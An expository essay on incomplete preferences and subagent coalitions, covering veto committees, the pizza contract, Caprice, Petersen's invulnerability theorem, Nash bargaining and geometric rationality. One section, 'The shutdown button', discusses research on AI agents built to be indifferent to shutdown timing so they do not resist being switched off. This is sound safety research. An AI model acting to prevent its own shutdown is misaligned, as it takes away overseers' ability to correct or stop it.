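Spender agreed to the drift because, at the start, a point in month ten was worth only a thousandth of a point to it. When month ten comes, that point has its full value to Spender, which now has only 0.3% of the weight. Spender has more reason to break the agreement than the pessimist on the frozen lake did, because the pessimist could expect its situation to improve, while Spender knows that its weight will only fall. The plan will therefore hold only if the agreement is binding.

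Spender's complaint may not be fair. Millner and Heal imagine twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit a fortune at 60 and split it equally. Ada spends her half while Bertha saves hers. A planner who applied the same weights again when they were 70 would give some of Bertha's savings to Ada. Most people would find that unfair, because Ada has already enjoyed spending her share. By the same reasoning, Spender has no claim to get its way again, because it already did early on.

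But this depends on Spender being the same subagent throughout. Millner and Heal contrast the twins with a country that discovers oil, where each generation decides how much to extract. People born later never agreed to the first generation's plan and got nothing from its early spending. If the Spender of month ten is more like a new generation than like an older Ada, then earlier subagents imposed the first plan on it.

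Pitis takes this worry seriously, since perfect consistency makes the agent's first-day preferences decisive forever. He proposes letting the weights drift as the rule requires, but moving them part of the way back at every step towards the weights the agent would choose afresh. He tries this on the agent that chooses between work and play, now supposing that over ten days it comes to value an occasional day of play. Under full consistency, the agent plays once and then works forever, which is worth 3.20 by its first-day preferences. If the weights move 10% of the way back at each step, it plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every tenth day, which is worth 3.11 by the same preferences. The agent's later preferences then affect what it does, and the value by its first-day preferences falls by only 3%. That seems a good compromise for an agent that expects its goals to change.

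### Is present bias a sign of subagents?

Jackson and Yariv suggest that people may be present-biased because each person combines several motives with different time horizons. They cite brain-imaging studies suggesting that separate processes respond to immediate and delayed rewards. If they are right, a person's broken resolutions would be evidence that the person is a coalition of subagents.

It is unclear how present-biased people are. Jackson and Yariv call the evidence mixed, because models with present bias fit how people save and exercise, but many people look consistent in simple laboratory choices. Choices about money are hard to interpret. Someone offered $10 today or $15 next month can borrow or draw on savings, so the answer may reflect the interest rate they face rather than their patience. Averaging also produces present bias, so a researcher who pools the answers of many consistent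 people can find a bias that none of them has.

Where the bias is real, it's hard to tell from its shape whether it comes from the subagents, from the way they combine, or from both. Suppose one subagent cares only about the present, another has a discount factor of 0.9, and they have equal weights. The coalition's discounts are 1, 0.45, 0.405 and so on. A single agent who discounts at 0.9 and also halves the value of everything that isn't immediate would have the same discounts. The subagents may also be present-biased themselves. *Aggregating time preferences with decreasing impatience* (Anchugina, Ryan and Slinko, 2016) shows that combining such members, if their degrees of bias differ, gives a group more biased than its least biased member.

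Uncertainty can produce the same curve in an agent without subagents, as Sozou showed in 1998. Suppose Ana is perfectly patient but fears that her travel company will go bust before she can travel. She thinks the monthly risk is equally likely to be 50% or 10%. Her discounts for one and two months are then 0.70 and 0.53, the same as the coalition's. But if the company survives the first month, she will think the lower risk more likely and wait for the longer trip as planned. This Ana and one who will break her plan would give the same answers to a questionnaire filled in on one day, so you would have to see what she does a month later to tell them apart.

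Even a real reversal would be evidence only for a coalition whose subagents can't hold each other to their first plan. If they could, they would let the weights drift, and Ana would take the longer trip. So if her broken plans do come from Spender and Saver, the two must be negotiating from scratch every month.

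## A committee in which every subagent has a veto

Subagents that cannot hold each other to a plan can still protect themselves with a veto. A veto committee is a coalition that makes a change only if no subagent objects. Suppose Ana hikes on Saturdays and a piano teacher offers her a Saturday lesson. Her Exercise subagent objects, so she keeps hiking. If she had already been taking the lessons when a hiking club invited her to join, her Music subagent would have objected and she would have kept playing. Nobody has to choose weights or compare the subagents' utilities, but what Ana does depends on which activity she happened to take up first.

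In *Why Subagents?* (2019), John Wentworth proposed veto committees as a general model of agents that cannot be exploited. In 2023, he changed his mind and argued that their members would do better to bargain their vetoes away.

### Two toppings

One member of Wentworth's committee cares only about having pepperoni on a pizza, and the other cares only about having mushrooms. The committee will swap a plain cheese pizza for one with either topping, and will swap that for one with both. But it won't swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or the reverse.

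The committee's preferences are incomplete because they leave pepperoni and mushroom unranked. An agent that ranked them equally would switch from pepperoni to mushroom for the smallest bonus, but this committee would turn down a mushroom pizza with a free drink unless the pepperoni lover valued the drink more than the pepperoni.

Nobody can lead the committee in a circle the way the dean led the job candidate. Every swap it makes for something it prefers raises at least one member's utility and lowers nobody's, so the sum of their utilities rises each time and the committee can't end up back where it started.

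A single utility function can describe the trades the committee makes, but not all the ones it refuses. If cheese is worth 0, pepperoni 1, mushroom 2 and both toppings 3, every trade the committee makes raises the number. But these numbers also imply that it would swap pepperoni for mushroom, which it never does. Switching the two numbers would fit its trades equally well, but would wrongly imply the opposite swap. Wentworth calls this a "weak" utility function. With such a function, the missing preference looks like something we haven't found out yet, when the committee actually wants to keep whichever of the two pizzas it has.

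### How many members a committee needs

Wentworth's main claim is that a veto committee can represent any acyclic preferences over a finite set of options. Each member gets a complete ranking that agrees with every preference the whole agent has. Where the agent has no preference between two options, one member must rank the first higher and another must rank the second higher, so that one of them will veto a swap in either direction.

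The smallest number of members that can do this is called the order dimension of the preferences. It is one if the preferences are complete and two for the pizzas above. With three optional toppings there are eight possible pizzas, and a committee that always accepts an extra topping but never gives one up needs three members. With ten toppings there are 1,024 possible pizzas, and the committee needs ten members. If there are infinitely many options, it may need infinitely many members.

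The order dimension can differ from the number of parts inside an agent. A hundred diners who all ranked the pizzas in one of two ways would behave like a committee of two, and so would one person who liked both toppings and hated changing an order.

### Preferences that depend on history

An agent's preferences can also depend on how it got where it is. In one of Wentworth's examples, a traveller prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. We can describe this traveller without contradiction by splitting New York into two states, one for each way of arriving. The traveller has no preference between these two states because it can't move directly from one to the other.

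Wentworth came to this idea through financial markets. Markets are hard to exploit, but they need not act as if they maximised something. A market's behaviour depends on how wealth is distributed among its traders, which outsiders can't infer from the prices.

Suppose apples and bananas cost $1 each. Alice always spends three quarters of her money on apples and the rest on bananas, and Bob does the reverse. They have $100 between them. If a run of lucky bets has given Alice $80 of it, they buy 65 apples and 35 bananas. If Bob has the $80, they buy 35 apples and 65 bananas. A single shopper with fixed tastes would have no reason to buy different baskets with the same money at the same prices. Neither Alice nor Bob will give the other money, so the pair never chooses to move from one distribution of wealth to the other. This is the same kind of gap as the one between pepperoni and mushroom,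 with Alice and Bob as the members of the committee.

Wentworth suggested that people are like this too, since their behaviour depends so much on their history. A reader doubted that a mind waits for unanimous agreement. The reply was that the unanimity is only approximate. Some subagents are strong enough to block a particular decision, and if you ignore the rest, what remains looks like a veto committee. That seems a fair description of Ana's Saturdays, but it gives up much of the precision that made the model attractive. Wentworth also left out uncertainty, so the result doesn't cover how a committee should choose between gambles.

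### The pizza contract

A veto committee never loses what it has, but it can miss gains. Wentworth and David Lorell make this argument in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) and credit it to Nate, presumably the AI researcher Nate Soares. They illustrate it with their own tastes in pizza.

| Pizza, in John's order | Utility for John | Utility for David |
|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
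| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can never get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy.

They could agree in advance to give up these two vetoes. Whether both would gain depends on which offers they expect. Suppose they get one offer per pizza. A quarter of the time they start with mushroom and can swap it for anchovy. The rest of the time they start with anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni.

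| Plan | John expects | David expects |
|---|---|---|
| Both use their vetoes | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| Only John gives up his veto | 1 | 3 |
| Only David gives up his veto | 2.75 | 1.75 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| John gives up his; David gives up his with probability 1/3 | 1.5 | 2.75 |

David refuses the plain exchange of vetoes in the fourth row because he would lose anchovy three times as often as he gained it. The contract in the last row solves this by randomizing. John's concession turns mushroom into anchovy a quarter of the time. David's turns anchovy into pepperoni a third of three quarters of the time, which is also a quarter. They get anchovy exactly as often as before, and pepperoni as often as they would have had mushroom.

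The size of the utilities doesn't matter, because any two people who both prefer pepperoni to mushroom would gain from a contract that keeps anchovy's share the same.

John would veto the contract in which only he gives up a veto, and David would veto the one in which both do, yet before the dice are rolled they both accept a lottery between the two. No expected-utility maximiser would accept a lottery between two contracts it would reject individually. Dai's paperclip and staple makers present the same puzzle, with the same outcome. If David loses his veto, the committee has one complete ranking: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese. If he keeps it, the only pair the committee cannot rank is anchovy and pepperoni, which a utility function can treat as a tie.

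### Strong incompleteness

Wentworth and Lorell generalise the example to strongly incomplete preferences, in which an agent prefers one option to another and ranks a third against neither. In the example, the agent prefers pepperoni to mushroom, and anchovy is the third option. No utility function fits such preferences, because anchovy would need the same number as both pepperoni and mushroom, which must have different numbers.

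By this definition, the 2019 committee with two toppings is not strongly incomplete. Its only gap is between pepperoni and mushroom, so a function that gives both the same number works, as long as the agent needs some small incentive to swap. But if the kitchen also has olives, which both members like a little, the committee prefers pepperoni with olives to plain pepperoni and still won't swap mushroom for either. If a gap remains after a small bonus like this, the preferences are always strongly incomplete.

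Their argument that strong incompleteness is wasteful works like the pizza contract. The first member gives up a veto with some probability, which makes the third option more common, and the second gives one up with another probability, which makes it rarer. If both probabilities are 1, the third option may be more or less common than it was under the vetoes. Lowering the probability that has too much effect changes the frequency continuously, so at some point it must match the original. The only net change is that the agent sometimes gets the higher-ranked of the two ranked options when it used to get the lower-ranked one.

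Preferences that are not strongly incomplete always fit a utility function. You can build one by grouping options that have no preference between them, then numbering the groups from worst to best. This works because if any option in one group is preferred to any option in another, every option in the first must be preferred to every option in the second. Otherwise, some option would be unranked against two options that are ranked against each other, which would make the preferences strongly incomplete.

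So a committee ends up with a utility function if its members keep signing contracts until no further contract would help them all. Some economists say that real markets have no single utility function. Wentworth and Lorell reply that, if so, somebody could make money by designing the missing contracts and taking a share of the gains.

However, the function this argument produces only ranks outcomes. It doesn't determine how the committee compares gambles, which is the part of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem that depends on the independence axiom. When a reader of *Why Not Subagents?* asked about that axiom, the author replied that they hadn't looked much into violations of it.

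### What could stop them signing

John and David plan ahead when they sign the contract but, inconsistently, consider only the pizza in front of them when they trade. If many vegetarians are about to offer sausage for mushroom, John and David should want mushroom even though neither much likes it, and should want it less as the evening goes on and the vegetarians go home. Wentworth and Lorell accept that a full version of the argument would need a contract covering a whole policy that can respond to new information. They defend the simple version for cases where something with foresight, such as a designer or evolution, shapes an agent that has none.

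The contract also depends on shared beliefs about the offers. Suppose John still thinks they will start with anchovy three quarters of the time, but David thinks they will do so 95% of the time. If John always gives up his veto, he gains only if David gives up his with a probability above 1/6 (about 17%). David now gains only if that probability is below about 11%. So no probability is acceptable to both, although they might do better by betting on the offers.

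If nobody ever offers pepperoni for anchovy, John gets nothing in return for his concession and won't make it. A reader raised a version in which the swap trades John's life for David's and no later trade can reverse it. Wentworth agreed that the argument weakens when some trades have zero probability. You can still fill in the missing preference, but the committee gains nothing from it because the offer it concerns is never made.

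Contracts can also be expensive, and another commenter pointed to a theorem implying that even free ones might fail. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite studied a seller and a buyer who each know only their own valuation of an item, so neither can be sure a sale would benefit both. They proved that if both can walk away and no outsider subsidises them, no procedure leads to a sale in every case where the buyer values the item more. The seller has a reason to overstate their valuation and the buyer to understate theirs, so some deals that would benefit both fail. If both valuations are equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $1, even the best procedure leads to a sale only when the buyer's valuation is at least 25 cents higher, which loses about 16% of the possible gains.

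The theorem is less of a problem for the pizza contract than it first appears. A contract that keeps anchovy's share constant is good for David however much he minds pepperoni, so John doesn't need to know how much that is. He does need to know how David ranks the pizzas, though. If David secretly preferred pepperoni to anchovy, he would accept that swap for nothing, but he could pretend otherwise to get John's veto in exchange. John might therefore refuse the contract even when David is honest, for fear that he is lying.

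The contract also has to be binding, because once they have an anchovy pizza and David has lost the dice roll, he would be better off refusing the pepperoni.

### A rule that looks ahead

Thornley thinks that Wentworth and Lorell have found a fault in one way of using incomplete preferences. John and David follow what Thornley calls a myopic veto rule, which rejects any offer that either of them likes less than the current pizza. In the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley proposes another rule, Caprice. It forbids a sequence of trades if some other available sequence is at least as good by every utility function and better by at least one. The agent may choose any of the remaining sequences.

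The two rules give different results in a single-sweetening money pump. The agent has a mushroom pizza, which it can keep or swap for anchovy. If it swaps, it can then keep the anchovy or swap again for pepperoni, the "sweetened" version of mushroom.

| Final pizza | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom, by refusing the first swap | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy, by making one swap | 1 | 3 |
| Pepperoni, by making both swaps | 3 | 2 |

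Under the veto rule, John blocks the first swap, so they are left with mushroom even though both would have preferred pepperoni. Caprice rules out keeping the mushroom for that reason, so the agent makes the first swap and may then stop at anchovy or go on to pepperoni. This avoids the dominated outcome without giving the agent a preference between anchovy and pepperoni.

In a pump that runs the other way, the agent starts with pepperoni and is offered anchovy, then mushroom. An agent that chose arbitrarily at each gap could give up pepperoni and end up with mushroom. Caprice prevents this too, because an agent following it never chooses anything worse than an option it has already turned down.

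Wentworth replied that real agents seldom know which offers are coming. When somebody offers John and David anchovy for their mushroom, they can't be sure that a pepperoni offer will follow. Thornley answered by treating the first swap as a gamble. If there is a 60% chance of a pepperoni offer, the plan to swap now and accept pepperoni if it is offered is worth 2.2 to John and 2.4 to David. Each would get less from keeping the mushroom, so the agent must swap. If the chance is only 40%, the plan is worth 1.8 to John, so he would rather keep the mushroom. David would still rather swap, and the rule allows the agent to do either.

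Thornley compares an agent that doesn't foresee the later offer to someone who fails to buy a lottery ticket that would have won. The agent has missed something, but it doesn't know that, so the loss gives it no reason to change its preferences. Only an outside designer with more foresight would have such a reason.

Thornley doubts that even a designer can always help. Suppose a short-sighted agent must choose between mushroom and anchovy, and one choice would later let it get an improved version of the pizza it passed up. If either choice is equally likely to be the one that leads to the improvement, the agent will miss out half the time, whatever preference the designer gives it. Wentworth thought such examples worked only because they ruled out so many other trades. He also noticed that none of the agents in them wanted to keep the gaps in their preferences, and that at most they were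 indifferent to filling them.

The contract with one offer is a harder test for Caprice than the money pump. When the subagents have mushroom and are offered only anchovy, refusing is not worse for both of them than accepting. The same is true when they have anchovy and are offered pepperoni. If the agent waits to decide until it sees the pizza, Caprice therefore lets it refuse every time, and it can expect the same 1.25 and 2.5 as under the vetoes.

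To avoid this loss, the agent has to apply the rule before the first pizza arrives, consider plans that use dice, and stick to the plan it picks. Caprice then excludes every plan in which John and David both sometimes veto. The agent is then doing much the same thing as signing Wentworth and Lorell's contract.

### Petersen's theorem

Sami Petersen turned Thornley's idea into a set of theorems in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if its preferences never force it into a sure loss and it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. Under Petersen's proposed rule, the agent rejects any plan it likes less than another available plan, along with any plan it ranks equal to a rejected one. If several plans are left, it avoids any that were worse than an alternative at an earlier stage. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule is invulnerable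 even if its preferences are incomplete.

The proof covers agents that work backwards from the end of the decision, as Gustafsson's job candidate did, even when they are uncertain about what will happen. It also covers agents that make a fresh plan at every step, provided the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent intends to do after it. The agent's preferences can be intransitive, as long as no chain of options, each at least as good as the one before, includes a strict improvement and ends where it began.

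This result is compatible with the pizza contract. Petersen's agent chooses from a finite list of plans, and if that list contains only the first four plans in the contract table, none of the other three is better than the vetoes for both John and David. If the agent can also use a die roll at the start, the list includes the contract, which is better for both of them, so the agent no longer chooses the vetoes.

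Petersen also asks whether the rule makes the agent gradually complete its preferences, so that it ends up with a utility function anyway. A reader had raised a similar objection to Caprice, because an agent that has given up pepperoni for anchovy must then refuse mushroom. Thornley accepted this, but pointed out that the preferences would become complete only after the agent had faced a very wide range of choices, which it might never do.

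Petersen's answer relies on the difference between what an agent does and what it was free to do. A hungry and thirsty mule cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, you can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't mean it preferred hay. Wentworth found this unconvincing. On his reading, the agent picks a plan at the start and then acts as if it had complete preferences, so the rule only moves the completion of its preferences to that first choice.

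They seem to describe different tests. If an agent makes one plan for its whole life, an observer may well find a complete ranking that fits that life. Repeated choices can rule such a ranking out. Suppose Ana, when offered both, sometimes chooses a hike with a packed lunch and sometimes the piano. If she ranked them equally, adding a free lesson to the piano would make her choose the piano every time. If she still sometimes chooses the hike, no single ranking fits her choices.

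Petersen concedes that an agent facing options it hadn't foreseen may have to act as if it had filled some of the gaps in its preferences. This has a limit if the options fall into separate classes, where the agent ranks every pair within a class and no pair from different classes. The agent then always remains free to choose between the best options of each class.

But a veto committee's options will rarely divide like this. John and David can't compare mushroom with anchovy, but they both rank sausage above either, so comparisons with sausage link all three options. This happens whenever some option pleases every subagent, so Petersen's limit gives little assurance that a coalition would keep its gaps.

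### The shutdown button

The dispute began with a 2023 contest entry in which Thornley suggested building AI agents that have no preference between being shut down earlier or later, so that they would not spend resources trying to prevent or cause the press of a shutdown button. Wentworth and Lorell wrote their post because their argument, if right, would make such gaps in preference unstable. A new version of Thornley's proposal appeared in September 2025 under the name POST-agency, and the journal *Theory and Decision* has accepted Petersen's paper on choice without the completeness axiom. Neither the proposal nor the paper settles whether a capable AI would keep its preference gaps in practice, which also depends on how people train it.

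### Whose gain it is

In the discussion under *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen asked Wentworth to identify a commitment that the agent itself, not just its negotiating subagents, would prefer. Wentworth expected that an agent with the same incomplete preferences would make any commitment the subagents would agree to, but had never worked through the mathematics.

The independence axiom is enough to show that the agent gains from the pizza contract. An agent that prefers pepperoni to mushroom must also prefer a gamble with a 75% chance of anchovy and a 25% chance of pepperoni to the same gamble with mushroom in place of pepperoni. The contract makes only this change, so the agent gains whether or not it contains subagents. More generally, if the agent prefers whatever all its subagents prefer, then by definition anything that benefits each of them benefits the agent.

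Caprice can permit choices that a committee with vetoes would block. It allows the agent to swap mushroom for anchovy and stop there. The agent is no worse off by its own incomplete preferences, but John's utility has fallen from 2 to 1. If John had a veto, he would block that first swap unless David had promised at least an even chance of going on to pepperoni. Caprice therefore suits an agent that has incomplete preferences but no subagents who can object. A committee whose members can object would need a contract before it could follow the rule.

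Thornley and Petersen have therefore shown that incomplete preferences need not lead to dominated choices, contrary to Wentworth and Lorell's claim. But Wentworth and Lorell seem to be right about the kind of coalition they started with. If subagents know each other's rankings, expect the same offers and can make binding commitments, they have good reason to give up vetoes that leave them all worse off.

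They still have to agree on the terms. If John always gives up his veto, neither of them is worse off than before as long as David gives up his with a probability between 1/6 and 2/3. At 1/6, John still expects 1.25, as he did under the vetoes, and David gets the whole gain. At 2/3, David still expects 2.5 and John gets the whole gain.

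## A coalition that bargains for fairness

If John always gives up his veto, he and David still have to agree on q, the probability that David gives up his. John wants q to be high and David wants it to be low. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) proposed a rule for settling such cases. Each bargainer's gain from an agreement is measured against the disagreement point, which is what they each get if they reach no agreement. The bargainers should choose the agreement for which the product of their gains is highest.

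Compared with keeping both vetoes, John gains 1.5q − 0.25 and David gains 0.5 − 0.75q. The product of these gains is highest when q is 5/12. John then expects about 1.63, up from 1.25, and David about 2.69, up from 2.5.

### Why multiply?

Nash derived the product from four conditions. The bargainers never settle for an agreement if another would be better for both. The units of their utilities don't affect which agreement they choose. If swapping the two bargainers would leave the set of possible agreements unchanged, they gain equally. Removing agreements they wouldn't have chosen doesn't change their choice.

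We can show that these conditions lead to the product by choosing units so that the agreement with the highest product gives each bargainer a gain of 1. No other agreement can then have gains that add up to more than 2, because mixing a small chance of such an agreement into the first one would push the product above 1. All the possible agreements therefore fit inside a large square that is symmetric between the bargainers and has (1, 1) at the middle of one side. If everything in the square were available, they would choose (1, 1), since it is the best agreement that treats them equally. The real set of agreements is smaller but still includes (1, 1), so by the last condition they still choose it.

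In Nash's main example, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so the product of their gains is 60. If Bill kept the ball, he would gain 14 and Jack 4, and the product would be only 56. Handing over the ball cuts Bill's gain by 14% and raises Jack's by 25%. The rule compares percentages, so nobody has to decide whether a point of Bill's utility is worth a point of Jack's, as they would with Harsanyi's weighted sum.

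If some subagents deserve more influence than others, you can raise each gain to the power of that subagent's weight before multiplying. When each subagent's utility equals its share of Ana's week off, maximizing a weighted sum gives the whole week to the subagent with the larger weight. Maximizing the weighted product instead gives Exercise a share equal to its weight, so it gets 60% of the week if its weight is 0.6.

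In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) apply this rule to a person who is unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory is treated as a bargainer with a weight equal to the person's confidence in it. They point out that replacing a theory with two identical copies that share its weight doesn't change the outcome, because xᵃ times xᵇ is xᵃ⁺ᵇ. For the same reason, Ana doesn't have to decide whether Exercise is one subagent or two that want the same thing.

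### Geometric rationality

Garrabrant used the same mathematics to define a kind of rational preference. For each subagent, take the expected utility of a lottery in the ordinary way. Then combine these expected utilities by a weighted geometric average, which for two subagents is

E₁^w₁ × E₂^w₂.

An agent is geometrically rational if there are non-negative utility functions, and weights that add up to one, for which it always prefers the lottery with the higher average. Every expected-utility maximiser with a suitable utility function is geometrically rational, because it can be treated as a coalition with one member.

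A coalition of two subagents can strictly prefer a lottery to each of its outcomes. Suppose a hike is worth 1 to Exercise and 0 to Music, and a day at the piano is worth 0 to Exercise and 1 to Music. With equal weights, choosing either option for certain scores 0, but a coin toss between them gives each subagent an expected utility of 0.5, so it scores 0.5. Dai's paperclip and staple makers wanted a machine with this kind of preference.

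The order of the two averages matters. If Ana first combined her subagents' utilities for each outcome and then averaged over the coin, the toss would also score 0, and she would be an ordinary expected-utility maximiser.

This probably doesn't capture what people want from fairness. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine a donor who can't decide between fighting poverty and helping animals. Many people in that position want to split the money. If value rises in proportion to spending, a split is optimal under the rule, but so is tossing a suitably weighted coin for the whole sum. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split the money would be equally happy to toss for it.

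### Atlanta or Boston

Garrabrant rejects the independence axiom and defends this with a story about a married couple deciding where to spend the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob may also get a job in California, which he would like far more than either city. The story has no numbers, but these gains fit it:

| City | Alice's gain | Bob's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
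| Atlanta | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Boston | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| California | 2 | 10 | 20 |

If California is not an option, they choose Boston. Now suppose Bob has an 80% chance of getting the job. They will go to California if he gets it, so they only need to decide what to do if he doesn't.

| Plan | Alice expects | Bob expects | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 2.2 | 8.2 | 18.04 |
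| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 2.0 | 8.4 | 16.8 |

They now choose Atlanta as the fallback, because it raises what Alice expects by 10% and lowers what Bob expects by only about 2%. This violates independence, because mixing the same 80% chance of California into both options has reversed the couple's preference. They would choose Atlanta outright even if the chance of the job were only 20%. With a smaller chance, they would draw lots between the two cities.

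The couple is closer to an ordinary agent than it looks. At the plan they choose, an extra point for Alice adds 8.2 to the product and an extra point for Bob adds 2.2. Their plan is therefore also the best one for an expected-utility maximiser that puts 79% of its weight on Alice and 21% on Bob. Any maximiser of this kind prefers Atlanta to Boston if Alice's weight is above one half. The violation of independence appears only when you compare this decision with one where Bob has no prospect of a job, because the weights would then be different.

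### A penny for Boston

Agents that violate independence seem easy to exploit. Suppose somebody offers the couple a choice between the two plans, and they pick the one that ends in Atlanta. Bob then learns that he didn't get the job. The same person offers to let them go to Boston instead for a penny. If they recalculated the products, they would get 4 for Boston and 3 for Atlanta, so they would pay. They would end up a penny poorer than if they had picked the other plan at the start.

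Garrabrant says they turn the offer down. They chose Atlanta because Bob stood to gain so much from California, and they keep to that policy after the bad news. Decision theorists call an agent updateless if it keeps judging its choices by what it expected before it learned how things turned out. Garrabrant extends this to a couple who never discussed a fallback because the job looked certain. If the job disappears overnight, they can ask what they would have agreed to beforehand and do that.

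The refusal leaves Bob worse off, since he gets 1 in Atlanta and would get 2 in Boston. Like several earlier bargains, this one works only if the agreement is binding. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* (2025), an exposition of Garrabrant's ideas, points out that the couple also has to remember the chances it started with. It describes the couple's behaviour as wise, but lists as an open question how to make such agents consistent enough to rule out this kind of exploitation.

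### Paying Alice instead

A reader objected that if the job falls through, Bob could pay Alice to move to Boston. Suppose the payment lowers Bob's utility by 0.8 points and raises Alice's by 1.2. Boston with this payment gives Alice 3.2 and Bob 1.2, so both prefer it to Atlanta, and the couple's original plan was wasteful.

Garrabrant accepted that if the two can transfer utility at a fixed rate, they should maximise their total utility at that rate, and one should then compensate the other. But the story is deliberately about a decision so large that compensation might not be possible.

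Nash had already described what happens when bargainers have money. If his numbers for Bill and Jack were dollars, Bill would keep the ball, because he values it more. That would raise their total gain from 17 to 18, and Bill would pay Jack $5 so that each gained 9. With such payments, bargaining settles only who pays whom. The couple would choose between Atlanta and Boston by comparing totals, and the chance of California would no longer matter.

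*The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* gives an extreme example of the waste that payments can prevent. Alice and Bob must divide 100 tokens. Alice can exchange each token for a cent, and Bob can exchange each for $10 million. Without payments, Nash's rule gives them 50 tokens each, so Alice's half earns a total of 50 cents. With payments, Bob takes all the tokens and gives Alice $500 million.

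One commenter found it odd that Alice gets the same amount as she would if her own tokens were worth $10 million each. The post's author replied that the billion dollars depends on both of them agreeing, so they should share it equally. The equal split follows from assuming that neither gets anything if they disagree, and the example is unusual mainly because that assumption gives Alice so much power.

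Exercise and Music have no money, but they could compensate each other with future Saturdays or, as *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* suggests for subagents in general, with weight in later decisions. If Ana has many similar Saturdays ahead of her, such compensation seems realistic, and the objection is strong. The objection is weaker for a choice she makes once, such as whether to have children.

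### Adding the lost job to the outcome

Another reader argued that the couple can be an ordinary expected-utility maximiser if its utility function depends on facts as well as places. For example, the couple could care about Bob's wishes if he gets the job offer and about Alice's if he doesn't. Atlanta with an offer is then a different outcome from Atlanta without one, and the couple can prefer Atlanta to Boston in only one case. The reader thought this more natural than preferences that depend on the agent's own probabilities.

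The method does work for any one decision, much as adding the colour of the cake to the outcome gave Alice and Bob's robot a single utility function. But the outcome has to include more than "no offer", because the couple also has no offer when Bob never applied for a job, and in that case it prefers Boston. The utility function would have to distinguish a missed 80% chance from a missed 5% chance, and both from no chance at all. When outcomes are described in that much detail, almost any behaviour fits some utility function, so we learn little from finding one that fits the couple's.

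### Can a couple have preferences?

A third objection is that a rule for making group decisions, which economists call a social choice function, is a procedure rather than a preference. A group may have good practical reasons to use a rule that breaks the usual axioms, but the critic argues that this does not give us a new theory of rationality. The critic cites Harsanyi's theorem, by which only a weighted sum of the members' utilities gives the group preferences that are rational in the ordinary sense.

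The critic was answering Garrabrant, who had asked whether Bob can have preferences if the couple can't, and if so, why. The question matters for models of subagents because, if Bob is also a coalition, a rule that coalitions can't have preferences would apply to him too.

The couple's products also behave much like preferences. If the disagreement point stays fixed, they rank every pair of lotteries without cycles, and independence is the only expected utility axiom they violate. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt don't count this as an objection in itself, since any theory that really differs from expected utility must violate some axiom. But if the disagreement point changes with the available options, adding a third option can reverse the ranking of the first two, which makes it much harder to call the ranking a preference.

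### When the agreement starts

The most serious objection comes from a debate in ethics about prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more the worse off their recipients are. One version, ex-ante prioritarianism, applies this priority to what each person can expect before chance plays out. Nash's rule has the same structure, because maximising a product is the same as maximising a sum of logarithms, and a logarithm rises faster at small values.

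Gustafsson (2021) proves in *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto* that every such view can recommend a series of choices that lowers everyone's expectations. In a version with Ana, a fair coin toss has just determined whether Saturday will be dry or wet. She can divide the day, which gives each subagent 10, or give it all to the one that the weather suits, which gives that subagent 17 and the other 5.

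The products are 100 and 85, so Ana divides the day whatever the weather. But before the toss, each subagent had an even chance of getting 17 or 5 from the other plan, for an expected value of 11. By choosing fairly each time, Ana gives both subagents less than that.

She can avoid this by choosing a policy before the toss and keeping to it, as Garrabrant recommends. Decision theorists call this resolute choice. Gustafsson considers this reply and asks why the moment just before the toss should be special. We could equally well start from an earlier moment.

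Suppose that on their wedding day, Alice and Bob were equally likely to be the one who would later have an 80% chance of a dream job in California. If Alice is the one, California is worth 10 to her and 2 to Bob.

| Fallback for both of them | Alice expects on the wedding day | Bob expects on the wedding day | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 5.4 | 5.0 | 27.00 |
| Boston | 5.2 | 5.2 | 27.04 |

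So the couple goes to Boston if they start from the wedding day and to Atlanta if they start from Bob's application. Garrabrant suggests that they follow the policy they would have agreed to in advance, but this leaves open how far in advance.

Gustafsson considers two ways to fix the date. One is to use the first choice that each agent ever faced. But if one agent chooses after heads and another after tails, both agents' first choices may come after the toss, and the original problem returns. The other is to use the beginning of time, but it is unclear that people who might never have existed had any expectations then. This second difficulty seems just as bad for parts of one mind, since nobody knows when a part such as Music began.

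Gustafsson also objects that the resolute version requires knowingly favouring the better off. On a dry Saturday, Ana gives Exercise 17 and Music 5, although she could have given each 10. This is a serious problem for a view based on helping the worse off, but less serious for a coalition, because Music agreed to the gamble and expected to gain from it.

One commenter on Garrabrant's story would drop the policy and give more to whichever subagent has had worse luck, which makes fairness depend on what people actually get. Bob has just lost his dream job, so on this view he should get to live in Boston rather than also have to move to Atlanta.

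Another of Garrabrant's examples seems to support this. Two thirds of a person wants to save the world and one third wants to play video games. There are five possible worlds, and an hour of effort does five times as much good in the best one as in the worst. If the desire to play is a single subagent that cares equally about all five worlds, the person plays all day in the two worst worlds and never plays in the other three. Garrabrant thinks this treats the desire unfairly, because someone who wants to play doesn't care how much they would have played in some other world.

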